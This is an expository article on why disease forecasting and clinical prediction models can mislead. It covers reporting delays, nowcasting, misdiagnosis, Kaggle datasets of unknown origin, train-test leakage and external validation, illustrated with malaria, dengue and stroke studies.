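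The registers look more trustworthy. Their malaria rates rose and fell with mosquito biting rates, as expected, while the DHIS2 rates did not correlate significantly with biting rates. An earlier analysis of the registers by a different method also found reductions of about 16% in both districts. But the registers include only people who came to a clinic. The mosquito evidence is also inconclusive. Infectious bites fell by about 70%, and one transmission model cited in the article links a 90% fall in bites to a 38% fall in illness, so a large effect was possible.

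The study evaluated spraying, but its method depends on a forecast, so its findings partly apply to disease prediction. A model with spraying among its inputs would have learned from DHIS2 that spraying works about twice as well as it appears to in the register data, and would have forecast too few cases wherever the ministry sprayed next. It could still have scored well against later DHIS2 counts if the reporting pattern repeated. The study does not show that forecasts based on DHIS2 are generally inaccurate, because the researchers didn't score forecasts for ordinary months and had only two sprayed districts and one year of follow-up. However, they conclude that DHIS2 probably doesn't represent month-to-month changes there faithfully, and recommend analyzing it over longer periods.

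### Late and revised reports

Late reports distort a test even if every case eventually reaches the database. Researchers who back-test a model, or run it on past dates to see how well it would have predicted, usually download the data years later. By then, the count for the first week of March, for example, includes reports that arrived in April and May. A model that uses this count to forecast from early March is using information that no health officer had at the time.

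*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) shows how much later corrections to data can distort a comparison of forecasts. Earlier that year, Aygün and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that Google's system for writing scientific software produced better forecasts of US covid-19 hospital admissions than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It did 11% better on a score that penalizes forecast ranges for being too wide or missing the true count. But Google's system had used corrected figures, while the CDC's forecasters had used the figures available each week.

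Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed. The two systems scored the same where it changed by 1% or less, but Google's score was 31% better where it changed by more than a quarter. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference. This is strong evidence that the advantage came from the corrected data. The system itself may still be good, since a substantially revised version competed in real time the following season and topped the leader boards for all three diseases it forecast.

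Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, measured delays in the database to which 46 countries and territories of the Americas send weekly dengue counts. The database overwrites old figures, so the team saved regular copies over two seasons. If a week's count starts at 90 and ends at 100, the first report was 90% complete. The counts took 13.9 weeks on average to settle, and 91.4% of countries had some delay. A few countries initially reported too many cases, perhaps because laboratories later ruled some out.

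Reporting delays were also longer in Cuba in July, in Suriname in November and in many countries around Christmas, probably because public offices closed for holidays. Severe outbreaks delayed reports more than large ones did. Back-tests that use final data therefore have the largest unfair advantage when forecasts are most useful. Susong and colleagues could not determine how much of the delay arose within countries and how much in sending figures abroad.

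Reporting delays affect warnings as well as average errors. Rysava, Madewell and colleagues (2026), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Assess Dengue Virus Transmission Risk in Travelers*, tested a rule that flags countries where unusually many US travelers catch dengue. For the typical country, using only the data available at the time, the rule missed a quarter of the high-risk months it identified with complete data. It missed none in Jamaica and Peru and all of them in Kenya. The typical warning lasted 3 months instead of 4.5, because gaps in the reports cut long episodes short.

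### Nowcasting

A model trained on final counts also has a problem in daily use, because its most recent inputs are always incomplete. In Brazil, fewer than half of dengue cases enter the reporting system within a week, and no more than 75% within four weeks. During a steady epidemic of 1,000 cases a week, the latest week would show fewer than 500 cases, and the week a month earlier would show at most 750. A model that treats these counts as complete will forecast a decline.

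Nowcasting means estimating the true current count before all the reports have arrived. The simplest version divides the latest count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by that stage. If 450 cases have been reported and the usual share is 45%, the nowcast is 1,000. This works as long as that share stays the same. If a new reporting system raises it to 90%, the same 1,000 cases will produce a first count of 900, and dividing by the old 45% will give a nowcast of 2,000.

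Xiao, Soares and colleagues (2025), in *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, saved Brazil's weekly dengue counts, including those for Rio de Janeiro, as they were first published between March 2024 and January 2025. They compared several nowcasts with the counts published about 15 weeks later. One came from InfoDengue, the country's dengue tracking system, which models the usual reporting delays in detail. Another ignored recent case reports and estimated cases from how often people searched Google for "dengue".

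The search-based nowcast had the smallest typical error in 12 of 26 states and InfoDengue's in 10. In Rio de Janeiro, the state had sped up its notifications during the epidemic, and InfoDengue's typical error was 8,469 cases a week, compared with 1,903 for the search-based method. Reusing the previous week's raw count would have given an error of 4,372, so correcting for delay made the estimates worse. In April 2024 another state, Espírito Santo, stopped sending its cases to the federal government. Xiao and colleagues could still produce search-based estimates for the state, but they left it out because they had nothing to score them against.

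Search data are also biased, because not everyone uses Google and news coverage can prompt healthy people to search. The search-based model was calibrated to past reported cases, so, like every nowcast of this kind, it estimates how many cases the reporting system will eventually record, not how many people are ill.

To test a model fairly, researchers need the data as first received. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) points out that economists have long kept such records, because official growth figures also change after publication. A health ministry could do the same by saving a dated copy of its DHIS2 data each week. Bracher and Funk advise issuing forecasts in real time where possible, and otherwise reconstructing what was known on each date. Researchers can still score the forecasts against the later, settled count.

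### Wrong and missing diagnoses

Patient-level models have a related problem because the test used to determine who had the disease makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people at a clinic have malaria, and the reference test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of people without the disease). A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 infected people.

| | Reference test positive | Reference test negative | Total |
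|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, and flagged by the model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not infected, and not flagged | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A researcher who trusts the reference test counts 125 malaria cases, of which the model flagged 80, so the perfect model appears to have a sensitivity of 64%. Its PPV appears to be 80%, since the test was negative for 20 of the 100 people it flagged. If only 1% of patients were infected, the model's apparent sensitivity would fall to about 14%, because most of the test's positive results would then be false. A model that copied the reference test, including its mistakes, would score 100% on both measures.

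A model can learn some of those mistakes if they follow a pattern. Elmi notes that the most common kind of malaria test misses parasites that lack certain genes. In a region where such parasites are common, a model that uses location would learn to predict that feverish patients rarely have malaria. Its predictions would then appear correct when checked with the same kind of test.

Clinics don't test everyone. Suppose 1,000 children have a fever and 100 of them have malaria. The health worker tests the 300 who look most likely to have it, including 80 of the infected ones. Counting the untested children as negative mislabels 20 infected children and trains the model partly to predict whom the health worker tests. Leaving them out raises the malaria rate in the data to 27%, compared with 10% among all the feverish children and about 3% among the untested ones. Unless the inputs capture what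 the health worker noticed, a model trained only on the tested children will overestimate the risk for the others.

In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of missing tests at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. Their models predicted which of 21 germs a patient with a respiratory infection was carrying. The untested patients were younger and less ill than the rest. Counting them as negative lowered the average AUC only from 0.770 to 0.765, and relabeling some true positives as negative in a simulation also had little effect. These results are mildly reassuring about how such errors affect the models' ability to rank patients by risk. But Hu and colleagues warn that the predicted probabilities may be wrong for outpatients with mild illness, because excluding incompletely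 tested patients left a sicker group.

When the reference test's error rates are known, arithmetic can correct the estimate of the overall share of people infected. In the example, 12.5% test positive. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.75 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives the true 10%.

Latent-class methods help when nobody knows the tests' error rates. They treat the true diagnosis as unobserved and estimate it from several imperfect tests. Three yes-or-no tests on the same patients produce eight possible patterns of results. The frequencies of these patterns supply seven independent numbers, since the eighth follows from the total. That is just enough to estimate how common the disease is and the sensitivity and specificity of each test, which makes seven unknowns. The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent among patients with the same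 true condition. Two rapid tests that detect the same protein break this assumption because they tend to miss the same patients, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are.

### Ways to limit the damage

For case counts, the most direct remedy is to estimate ascertainment and correct for it before forecasting, as the N1 to N3 adjustment and ZERO-G do. A single model can also correct and forecast together, with one part describing the epidemic and another describing how cases become reports. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues for this separation. However, 500 reports are equally consistent with 1,000 cases at 50% ascertainment and 625 cases at 80%. Distinguishing between them requires data from outside the case counts, such as a household survey or the number of people tested.

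How a model represents reporting errors also matters. In *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases*, Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio (2025) treat each weekly count as the true number plus a random error, and recommend allowing larger errors where doctors diagnose from symptoms alone. This makes the forecast more cautious, but errors that average zero can't represent a system that misses half its cases every week. Hosseini and colleagues tested the model in Florida, where they considered the counts accurate.

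It takes less work to give the model the reporting rate as an input. This has to be the rate known on the forecast date, since the final rate includes reports that came in later. The model may not use it to correct for missing reports, however. In Côte d'Ivoire, the malaria rates in the re-digitized registers tended to be lower in months with higher reporting rates. The adjustment for missing reports may have produced part of this link, because it raises the malaria rate more where the reporting rate is lower. Clinics may also fall behind on paperwork when they are busy with malaria patients.

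The reporting rate can also serve as a check. If the same inputs predict next month's reporting rate nearly as well as next month's malaria cases, some of the model's skill may come from predicting how completely clinics report. Outpatient visits for injuries can serve as a similar check. Malaria doesn't cause these visits, so if they rise whenever the malaria forecast does, the model is probably predicting when people can get to a clinic.

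Audits of paper registers provide evidence that calculations cannot. Elmi recommends focusing them on facilities with abrupt changes, repeated blanks, unusual runs of zeros or persistent lateness. For a forecasting study, auditing even a few districts would help if the audit covered both the training and test periods. Auditing only one period would show the level of ascertainment but not whether it changed.

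Researchers can also remove reports from a district where reporting is nearly complete, train the model on what remains, and score its forecasts against both the reduced counts and the complete ones. If the first score is good and the second is poor, the model has learned the pattern of missing reports. The removals should imitate real failures, such as a two-month hospital strike or rain that cuts off remote clinics. Deleting reports at random is too easy a test because it leaves the share of cases reported roughly constant.

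### When reported cases are the right target

For stocking clinics, a forecast of attendance is more useful than a forecast of true infections, because people who stay at home with malaria don't use up the clinic's drugs. InfoDengue makes a similar practical choice by counting suspected dengue cases for its early warnings, because laboratory confirmation takes longer and often misses real cases.

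Reported cases can undercount the patients a clinic sees. A clinic that treats 200 people but fails to send its report has still used 200 treatments. Confirmed cases are also a poor guide to how many tests to order, because a clinic with 1,000 feverish patients needs 1,000 tests even if only 200 of them have malaria.

More seriously, a stock-out lowers the count that determines the next order. If that clinic runs out of tests halfway through the month, it will confirm about 100 cases instead of 200. A model trained on confirmed cases will forecast lower demand, the district will send fewer supplies, and the next shortage will come sooner. Breaking the cycle requires records of how many patients arrived with a fever, how many treatments the clinic gave out and on which days it had none left. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) reported in June that the main US-funded supply operation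 for HIV programs was winding down, along with the data systems that track whether drugs reach health facilities. Most countries were due to lose that support by September.

What a model should predict depends on the decision it will inform. A ministry choosing which districts should get new bed nets needs to know where people are infected, including those who never reach a clinic. If it relies on reported cases, it will tend to send the nets to the districts with the best access to care.

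## Data of unknown origin and leaks between training and test data

The remedies for missing and late reports all need extra records, such as paper registers, household surveys or dated copies of a database, and few developers of prediction models can get them. But anyone can download a ready-made table of patients in a minute. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), says in The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) that collecting data is so slow and costly that finding existing data speeds up research dramatically.

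As a result, many studies describe the same few people. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on the records of 768 Pima women in Arizona. Easy access also leads to weak papers. Spick (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, counted studies that each linked a single factor to a disease using the same US national health survey. The count rose from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in 2024 by early October.

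In both cases, at least, it is known who the people were. This is often unknown for data from Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts more than 550,000 datasets, many uploaded by users who say little about where the data came from.

### Two tables on Kaggle

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two popular Kaggle datasets, one for predicting stroke and one for predicting diabetes, against the nine items on data origin in the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. Neither dataset met any of the nine items, and there was no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

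*В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the investigation, reports that the researchers found 653 documents that mentioned the tables. After they removed conference abstracts, theses, preprints and other unsuitable items, 125 peer-reviewed articles with prediction models remained. The stroke table was used in 103 of them, the diabetes table in 20 and both tables in one. The one that used both was a stroke paper that its journal had already retracted. The articles came from research groups in 32 countries.

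The stroke table has 5,110 rows, one per supposed patient. Ages stop abruptly at 82, and the distribution of blood sugar changes suddenly after a certain group of patient ID numbers. Only 0.3% of the values are missing, nearly all of them in body mass index (BMI). Clinics skip tests and lose results, so a table this complete needs an explanation. The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 rows, of which 6,939 are exact duplicates, and almost 30,000 of its supposed patients have a BMI between 27 and 28. The researchers consider some of these patterns biologically implausible, but Хусаинов notes that they don't claim to have proved that anyone invented the tables.

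Testing a model on held-back rows cannot show whether the data came from real patients. If somebody generated the stroke table with a formula that makes strokes more likely with age and blood sugar, a model will learn the formula from the training rows and predict the test rows well, because the same formula produced both. Its high score would provide no information about patients.

Comparing tables doesn't help much either. *Unlocking stroke prediction*, one of many studies that use Kaggle stroke data, reports that strokes make up 4.87% of the rows in the table that Gibson and colleagues examined. *Explainable machine learning for stroke risk prediction* describes another Kaggle table where the share is 29.78%. Without knowing who the patients were, nobody can tell which clinic either figure might apply to, so a predicted risk of 10% from a model trained on either table has no clear meaning.

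Real data of poorly documented origin can also mislead. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, researchers often assembled sets of lung images from several public sources. IEEE Spectrum reported that a team including Derek Driggs reviewed 62 of the better-documented studies and found that 16 had used images of children's lungs as the healthy group and adults' lungs as the covid-19 group. Models trained on these images could appear to detect covid-19 by telling children from adults.

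### Use in clinics and replies from those involved

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, model builders wrote in their articles that one model would be used at a hospital in Indonesia, another had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third was going into a local heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients the models affected. Another 11 models had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online in July 2026.

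The person who uploaded the stroke table warned that its source was confidential and that the data were for teaching, not research. The uploader of the diabetes table said the records came from several health-care providers but declined to name them. Some articles nevertheless gave a source for the stroke data. According to Retraction Watch, two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, and others mentioned the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts cannot all be right, but a reader who saw only one article would have had no reason to doubt it.

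A Kaggle spokesperson said that the site relies on its users to describe their data and that the two tables don't break its rules. The spokesperson added that synthetic datasets on the site are meant for developing and comparing software, not as evidence for medical decisions. Some researchers respect that limit. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that it is unclear whether its 1,000 records describe real patients, and uses them only to compare methods. But 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles in Gibson and colleagues' sample made practical recommendations.

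Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI, which together published 31 of the articles, all said they were investigating. Journals had retracted seven papers, a minority of the total, by July 2026 (QUT, 2026). The researchers behind one of the seven, a stroke paper in *Scientific Reports*, could provide no further information about the origin or accuracy of the data, and all of them disagree with the retraction (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The two researchers behind another retracted stroke model also disagree with its retraction (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026).

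Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of the paper by Hassan and colleagues, had defended the data by listing 25 other articles that used the same table. His reply shows that the practice is common, but 25 articles that trust one table provide no more evidence about its origin than one article does. Repeated use of the same data can still be mistaken for confirmation. Review articles had cited the models 86 times, counting one citation per review, and *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a 2024 review, includes ten studies based on Kaggle data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* took a better approach by recording which studies reused the same public dataset, so that ten tests on one table would not count as ten replications.

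Similar problems have arisen outside stroke and diabetes research. Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (2026) describes more than 90 papers on detecting autism that used unverified pictures of children gathered from autism websites. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) reports on more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no record of the owner's blood type.

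### Copies, synthetic cases and repeat visits

Leakage depends on how researchers divide and prepare the data, so it can occur even when they know where the data came from. Almost every leak makes the test score too high, because it gives the model some of the information that should be withheld for the test.

Only 249 of the 5,110 rows in the Kaggle stroke table are strokes, so researchers often duplicate those rows until there are about 20 copies of each, which gives the algorithm as many strokes as non-strokes to learn from. If they make the copies before setting aside a random fifth of the rows for testing, practically every stroke in the test set has an identical copy in the training set. A model can then recognize these strokes merely by memorizing rows.

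SMOTE, a popular alternative to copying, creates artificial cases partway between similar real ones. Using it before splitting the data also makes the test easier, because many artificial test cases then lie between cases the model has trained on.

Multiplying cases before the split also makes strokes about ten times too common in the test set, which inflates the PPV. A model that catches 80% of strokes and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else would have a PPV of 80% on that test set, but only 17% at the original stroke frequency. *Quantifying the imputation paradox* cites an audit of medical machine-learning papers in which creating artificial cases or rescaling the inputs before the split raised the AUC by up to 0.05, enough to put a worse model ahead of a better one. The remedy is to split first and multiply cases only in the training data.

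Repeat visits have a similar effect. Suppose a clinic has records of five visits from each of 200 children, and researchers train a model to predict which children have sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. If they randomly assign 80% of the visits to training, more than 99% of the test visits will be by children who also have a visit in the training data. Birth date, village and weight may be enough to identify a child, and the diagnosis never changes, so the model's score will be too high. The error will be larger for lasting conditions than for ones that come and go. To prevent this, researchers have to put all of a child's visits in either the training data or the test data.

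Exact duplicates in the diabetes table cause the same problem, but without patient identifiers nobody can tell whether two identical rows are one person entered twice. It is safest to keep identical rows in the same set, either training or test.

### Choosing variables with the answers in view

Researchers with many possible inputs often keep the ones most strongly related to the outcome. If they choose them using all the patients, including those in the test set, the model can score well on the test even when those inputs are related to the outcome only by chance.

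Suppose there are 100 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that are random, like coin tosses, and unrelated to the illness. By chance, about 28 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 60 patients. If a researcher keeps those 28, then sets 30 patients aside for testing and predicts each diagnosis by majority vote of the measurements, nearly 90% of the test predictions will be right. In new patients, the same method would be right half the time. The test would have shown this if the researcher had set the 30 patients aside before choosing the measurements.

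The bias grows with the number of candidate inputs and shrinks with the number of patients, so it matters most when records are few. It also arises when researchers try many models on the test set and report the best one, because the best score is usually partly due to chance.

An input can also reveal the answer. If a model predicts which feverish patients have malaria and one of its inputs is whether they received malaria drugs, it will score very well on past records. But when a health worker needs the prediction, nobody has prescribed anything yet. Researchers can catch this leak by checking when each input was recorded.

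### Splitting time and place

When a model is meant to forecast case counts, a random split puts data from after the forecast date into the training set. Suppose a district reports 100 malaria cases in January, 160 in February and 220 in March. If only February falls in the test set, a model can average the January and March counts and be exactly right. A health officer making the forecast at the end of January would not have the March count.

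The leak is more direct when the inputs include the previous month's cases, as they usually do. If a random split puts February in the test data and March in the training data, the training row for March contains the February count that the model is tested on. Random splits also divide each epidemic between the training and test data, so the model is never tested on an epidemic that is entirely absent from its training data. Both problems raise the test score, especially when counts change smoothly from month to month. Splitting by date avoids them, but not the separate leak from later data revisions.

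Splitting the data by date is also useful for patient-level models, since treatments and record-keeping change over time. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* reviewed 46 studies of models that predict deaths around birth, and none reported performance across calendar years.

A random split within the training data can also lead to poor tuning. Many researchers tune their models by cross-validation, dividing the training data into parts and testing on each part in turn. If they assign months to the parts at random, the tuning will favor models that are good at filling gaps between known months. A later test on a separate final period is still fair, but the chosen model may do worse on it than a better-tuned one.

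Information can also leak between neighboring places. Suppose two neighboring districts have 300 and 280 dengue cases in the same month because one epidemic has reached both. If one district is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can learn from the first that the month was bad and predict the second well. Its test score will then overestimate how well it would do in a distant region or in the next epidemic. The score would be fair if the model were meant to estimate cases in a district that had failed to report, using reports from its neighbors. Otherwise, researchers need to hold out whole regions, later periods or both.

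### A malaria model for Amhara, Ethiopia

These checks are easiest to apply when a paper fully describes its data and its split. In *Hybrid Predictive Modeling of Malaria Incidence in the Amhara Region, Ethiopia*, Azezew, Tesema and colleagues (2025) predicted monthly malaria cases by district from past cases, weather, land cover and population. The case reports came from the regional health bureau, but the paper doesn't give the years they cover. It has the placeholder "[Start Year–End Year]" instead, so a reader can't tell how many rainy seasons the test covered.

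Azezew and colleagues say that they split the data in date order to prevent leakage. They later say that they trained on 70% of the data, tested on 30% and tuned by five-fold cross-validation. These statements are compatible if the last 30% of months formed the test set, but the researchers don't confirm this or say whether the cross-validation mixed months. They describe filling in missing values before they describe the split. If they worked in that order, values from test months could have influenced the training data. Their formula for rescaling the inputs correctly uses only the training data.

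| Model | Average miss, in cases | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5.5 | −0.23 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.0 | −0.40 |
| AdaBoost | 5.6 | −0.16 |

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a flat line drawn at the average of the test data. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as the flat line and negative for worse ones. All three models did worse than the flat line. They could still have been useful, since nobody knows the average of future months in advance, and a simple rule available at the time might also have had a negative R².

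Azezew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their approach is more accurate than single-method models. They say they compared it with simpler models, but the paper contains no scores for those. Some of its numbers also can't be correct as printed. For *P. falciparum* cases, every model's root mean square error is smaller than its mean absolute error, which is impossible because squaring the errors gives extra weight to large ones. Swapped column headings would explain this.

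Leaks usually raise scores, so these low scores don't suggest that a leak inflated them, though they don't rule it out. The paper doesn't support its claim of accurate forecasts. It also doesn't show that malaria in Amhara is unpredictable, since the low scores may be due to these particular models or to the data.

### A malaria model for Ghana

*Hybrid Probabilistic Forecasting of Under-Five Malaria Admissions in Ghana* (Ansah-Narh, Afrane and Tandoh, 2026) uses ten years of monthly hospital admissions from the Ghana Health Service. Its hybrid model combines Holt-Winters, a standard method that projects a trend and a seasonal pattern, with a more flexible technique that also estimates uncertainty. The researchers trained the model on all the months up to a given date, forecast the next 12, then moved the date forward and repeated this over 2019–2023. This design keeps future months out of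 training, which makes it a much stronger test than a random split.

The paper's main result is an R² of 0.9906 for the hybrid, compared with 0.8213 for Holt-Winters alone. But the tables that compare forecasts leave out the hybrid and include only Holt-Winters and two other standard methods. The 0.9906 comes from a different table, where it is the R² of a Q–Q plot, which measures how closely a model's errors follow a bell curve. Errors of around ten admissions and errors of around 10,000 can follow a bell curve equally well, so this R² can't show that the forecasts are accurate.

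Ansah-Narh and colleagues also report that 94.2% of the errors were within two standard deviations of zero and 71.7% within one. These percentages correspond to 113 and 86 of 120 months, so the errors seem to come from the full ten years, including the months on which the model trained. About 95% of any bell-shaped set of errors lies within two of its own standard deviations, so the result doesn't show that the model's ranges would contain future counts.

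The researchers warn that such a high R² may partly reflect overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training data. They advise readers to rely on the tests on unseen months, but the paper gives no score for the hybrid on those tests.

The evidence on the standard methods is better, though incomplete. In tests on unseen months, Holt-Winters had significantly smaller squared errors than a straight-line trend, and its advantage over SARIMA fell just short of statistical significance. The size of the errors is unclear because the table doesn't state the units. The table lists a root mean square error of 0.107 and an average miss of 7.08 for Holt-Winters, which is impossible if both are in the same units.

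A model of the seasonal pattern forecasts these admissions better than a straight line does. We don't know whether the hybrid improves on Holt-Winters, because no one has scored both on the same unseen months.

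## External validation when events are few

Scoring the Ghanaian hybrid on unseen months would show how well it forecasts malaria admissions in Ghana, but not whether it works in Togo, or in Ghana after a vaccine has changed who falls ill. The more the test data differ from the data used to build the model, the more kinds of failure a test can expose. The hardest test is not always the most useful, because a ministry that wants forecasts for its own districts needs a test on later months more than a test abroad.

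### Reusing the same patients

Researchers with few deaths in their data are reluctant to set any aside for testing. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 children, 40 of whom died. Holding back a fifth of the children leaves about 32 deaths to train on and eight to test on, too few for either.

Resampling avoids this waste. With cross-validation, every child eventually gets a prediction from a model built without that child. For the bootstrap, researchers draw 1,000 children at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and build a model on that draw. They score it on the draw and again on the original children, and the first score is usually higher. The average gap over several hundred draws estimates how much a model's score on its own training data overstates its performance, and researchers subtract that amount from the score.

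Both methods detect overfitting, but they keep the hospital, staff and equipment the same, so they cannot detect a model's dependence on them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to detect hip fractures on x-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on randomly held-back patients. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from patients of similar age, weight and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The second fall is worrying because the type of scanner, unlike a patient's age, is not a legitimate clue to a fracture.

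### Testing on later months

Researchers usually validate forecasts of case numbers with rolling-origin testing. They train a model on the months up to a certain date, forecast the next few, then move the date forward and repeat. The Ghanaian study used this design for its standard methods.

For patient-level models, the equivalent is to train on earlier patients and test on later ones. The Malawian pneumonia model was tested in the reverse order, on children seen years before those in its training data.

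Testing a model on later data can show whether it stops working when treatment, reporting or the disease itself changes. The test covers only changes that happened during the test period in places that also supplied training data. For outbreaks, the small number of epidemics also makes the detection rate hard to estimate precisely. A model that caught both epidemics in the Bangladeshi dengue test could still have a true detection rate as low as 16%, the lower end of the 95% interval for two successes in two attempts. Catching ten out of ten would raise that lower end to 69%.

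Testing models over time matters a great deal for lymphatic filariasis, a disfiguring, mosquito-borne worm disease, because health programs fight it by repeatedly giving drugs to whole communities. Konuganti, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Lymphatic filariasis risk prediction models*, reviewed 26 studies and found four with external validation. All four tested the model in new places, such as previously unsurveyed villages or districts, but none tested it on a later period or a later phase of the drug program.

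This gap could hide a serious failure. Most of the 26 studies used climate and environment as inputs, and only two used the history of drug treatment. Suppose a model without treatment history is trained on surveys done before treatment starts. After five rounds of drugs, the altitude is the same and the rainfall much the same, so the model will predict nearly the same infection rate as before, even if the true rate has fallen. Testing it in another untreated village would not reveal the problem.

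### Leaving out one hospital

If the data come from several hospitals or districts, researchers can build the model on all but one site and test it on the one left out, repeating this until each site has been left out once. They can still train the final model on every site, so no deaths are excluded from its training data. Hu and colleagues did this with their seven hospitals in Sichuan. Their models predicted germs using only routine facts such as age, occupation, severity and date.

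The average AUC was 0.770 on a random fifth of the patients but 0.684 on the left-out hospitals. A shortage of training data can't explain the drop, since the models for the left-out hospitals each trained on more than 18,000 patients, compared with 17,116 for the random-split models.

The AUC also varied a lot between hospitals, from 0.618 to 0.736. A rough calculation from that spread gives a range of 0.57 to 0.80 for the AUC in an eighth, similar hospital. That calculation uses only seven hospitals, a small sample even though they supplied 21,395 patients.

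Part of the drop may come from patients within one hospital being more alike, rather than from a failure of the model to transfer. The median age at the seven hospitals ranged from 5 to 35 years. A random test set mixes patients from all of them, and wide differences in age make patients easier to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for heart and blood vessel disease, in which the median AUC was 0.76 in the data that built the models and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for the narrower range of patients in the external data raised the external median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss was due to the patients being more similar.

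Hu and colleagues call their test only "quasi-external". All seven hospitals are in one province, follow the same surveillance protocol and laboratory procedures, and supplied data for the same two and a half years. Seven of the 15 inputs describe the date, so models tested on one hospital could have learned from the other six which germs circulated in Sichuan in each season of those years. Testing on a hospital in another province, or on the same hospital a few years later, would be harder. Even with this easier test, Hu and colleagues concluded that they had not shown the models to be suitable for clinics.

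Researchers can also test predictions of case counts by training the model without one district and then testing it on that district. They should leave the test months out of the training data for every other district too, because case counts from neighboring districts in those months can leak information about the district being tested.

### Testing in another country

Countries differ in who gets ill, who reaches a hospital, how staff measure and record things, and what treatment they can offer, so testing a model in a new country changes all of these at once. One model for predicting death among hospital patients with covid-19 has had an unusually thorough test of this kind, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.77 and expect an AUC between 0.63 and 0.87 in a new group.

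The predicted probabilities transferred much less well. Overall, the number of deaths was 0.65 times what the model predicted, but for a new group of patients that ratio could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89. The model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one hospital and about half as many in another. Researchers can often correct such errors by recalibrating the model, but only after counting some local deaths.

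A test abroad can show that a model fails but not why. The patients may be different, or the same input may mean something different. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest x-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. Staff in a new country may also measure an input more carefully than the staff who supplied the training data, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that this can make predictions worse. For example, a model trained on rushed counts of children's breathing will have cut-offs that suit rushed counts.

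### Predictions issued in advance

In a prospective evaluation, nobody can adjust the model to fit the outcomes, because they haven't happened yet. The inputs are also as late and incomplete as they would be in daily use, so the evaluation can show, for example, that a crucial blood result usually comes back after the decision it was meant to inform.

Researchers can test a model silently, without showing its predictions to staff. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review of models for lung problems around surgery, recommends this as an intermediate step before clinical use. A silent test doesn't show whether staff would act on the predictions or whether patients would benefit.

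Validation can also mislead when staff see the predictions and act on them. Suppose a model gives each of 20 children a 50% risk of dying, so about ten deaths are expected. Nurses respond by giving all 20 oxygen early, and four die. Comparing predictions with outcomes would suggest that the model overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.5, although 50% may have been the correct risk without early oxygen.

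Prospective evaluation in one hospital is a stronger test than using that hospital's old records, but it does not replace a test somewhere else. It is also slow if deaths are rare.

### How often researchers do it

Most published models are never tested beyond the first of these designs. *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children* (Nkhono, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found external validation in 12%. *Global performance of machine learning models to predict all-cause mortality* (Delpino, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) found it in 8% of 88 studies of adults, most of them from richer countries. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a preprint on predictions from electronic health records, also found it in 8%.

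| Review | What the models predict | Studies | Externally validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konuganti and colleagues | Lymphatic filariasis | 26 | 4 |
| Nkhono and colleagues | Outcomes of children in hospital | 26 | 3 |
| Delpino and colleagues | Deaths from any cause in adults | 88 | 7 |
| *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods* | Various, from health records | 64 | 5 |
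| Geffroy and colleagues | Mosquito-borne disease | 81 | 0 |

Studies assessed calibration even less often, according to the reviews that counted this. Two of the 26 filariasis studies did so, as did four of the 64 studies of health records. Eight of the filariasis studies reported no validation of any kind.

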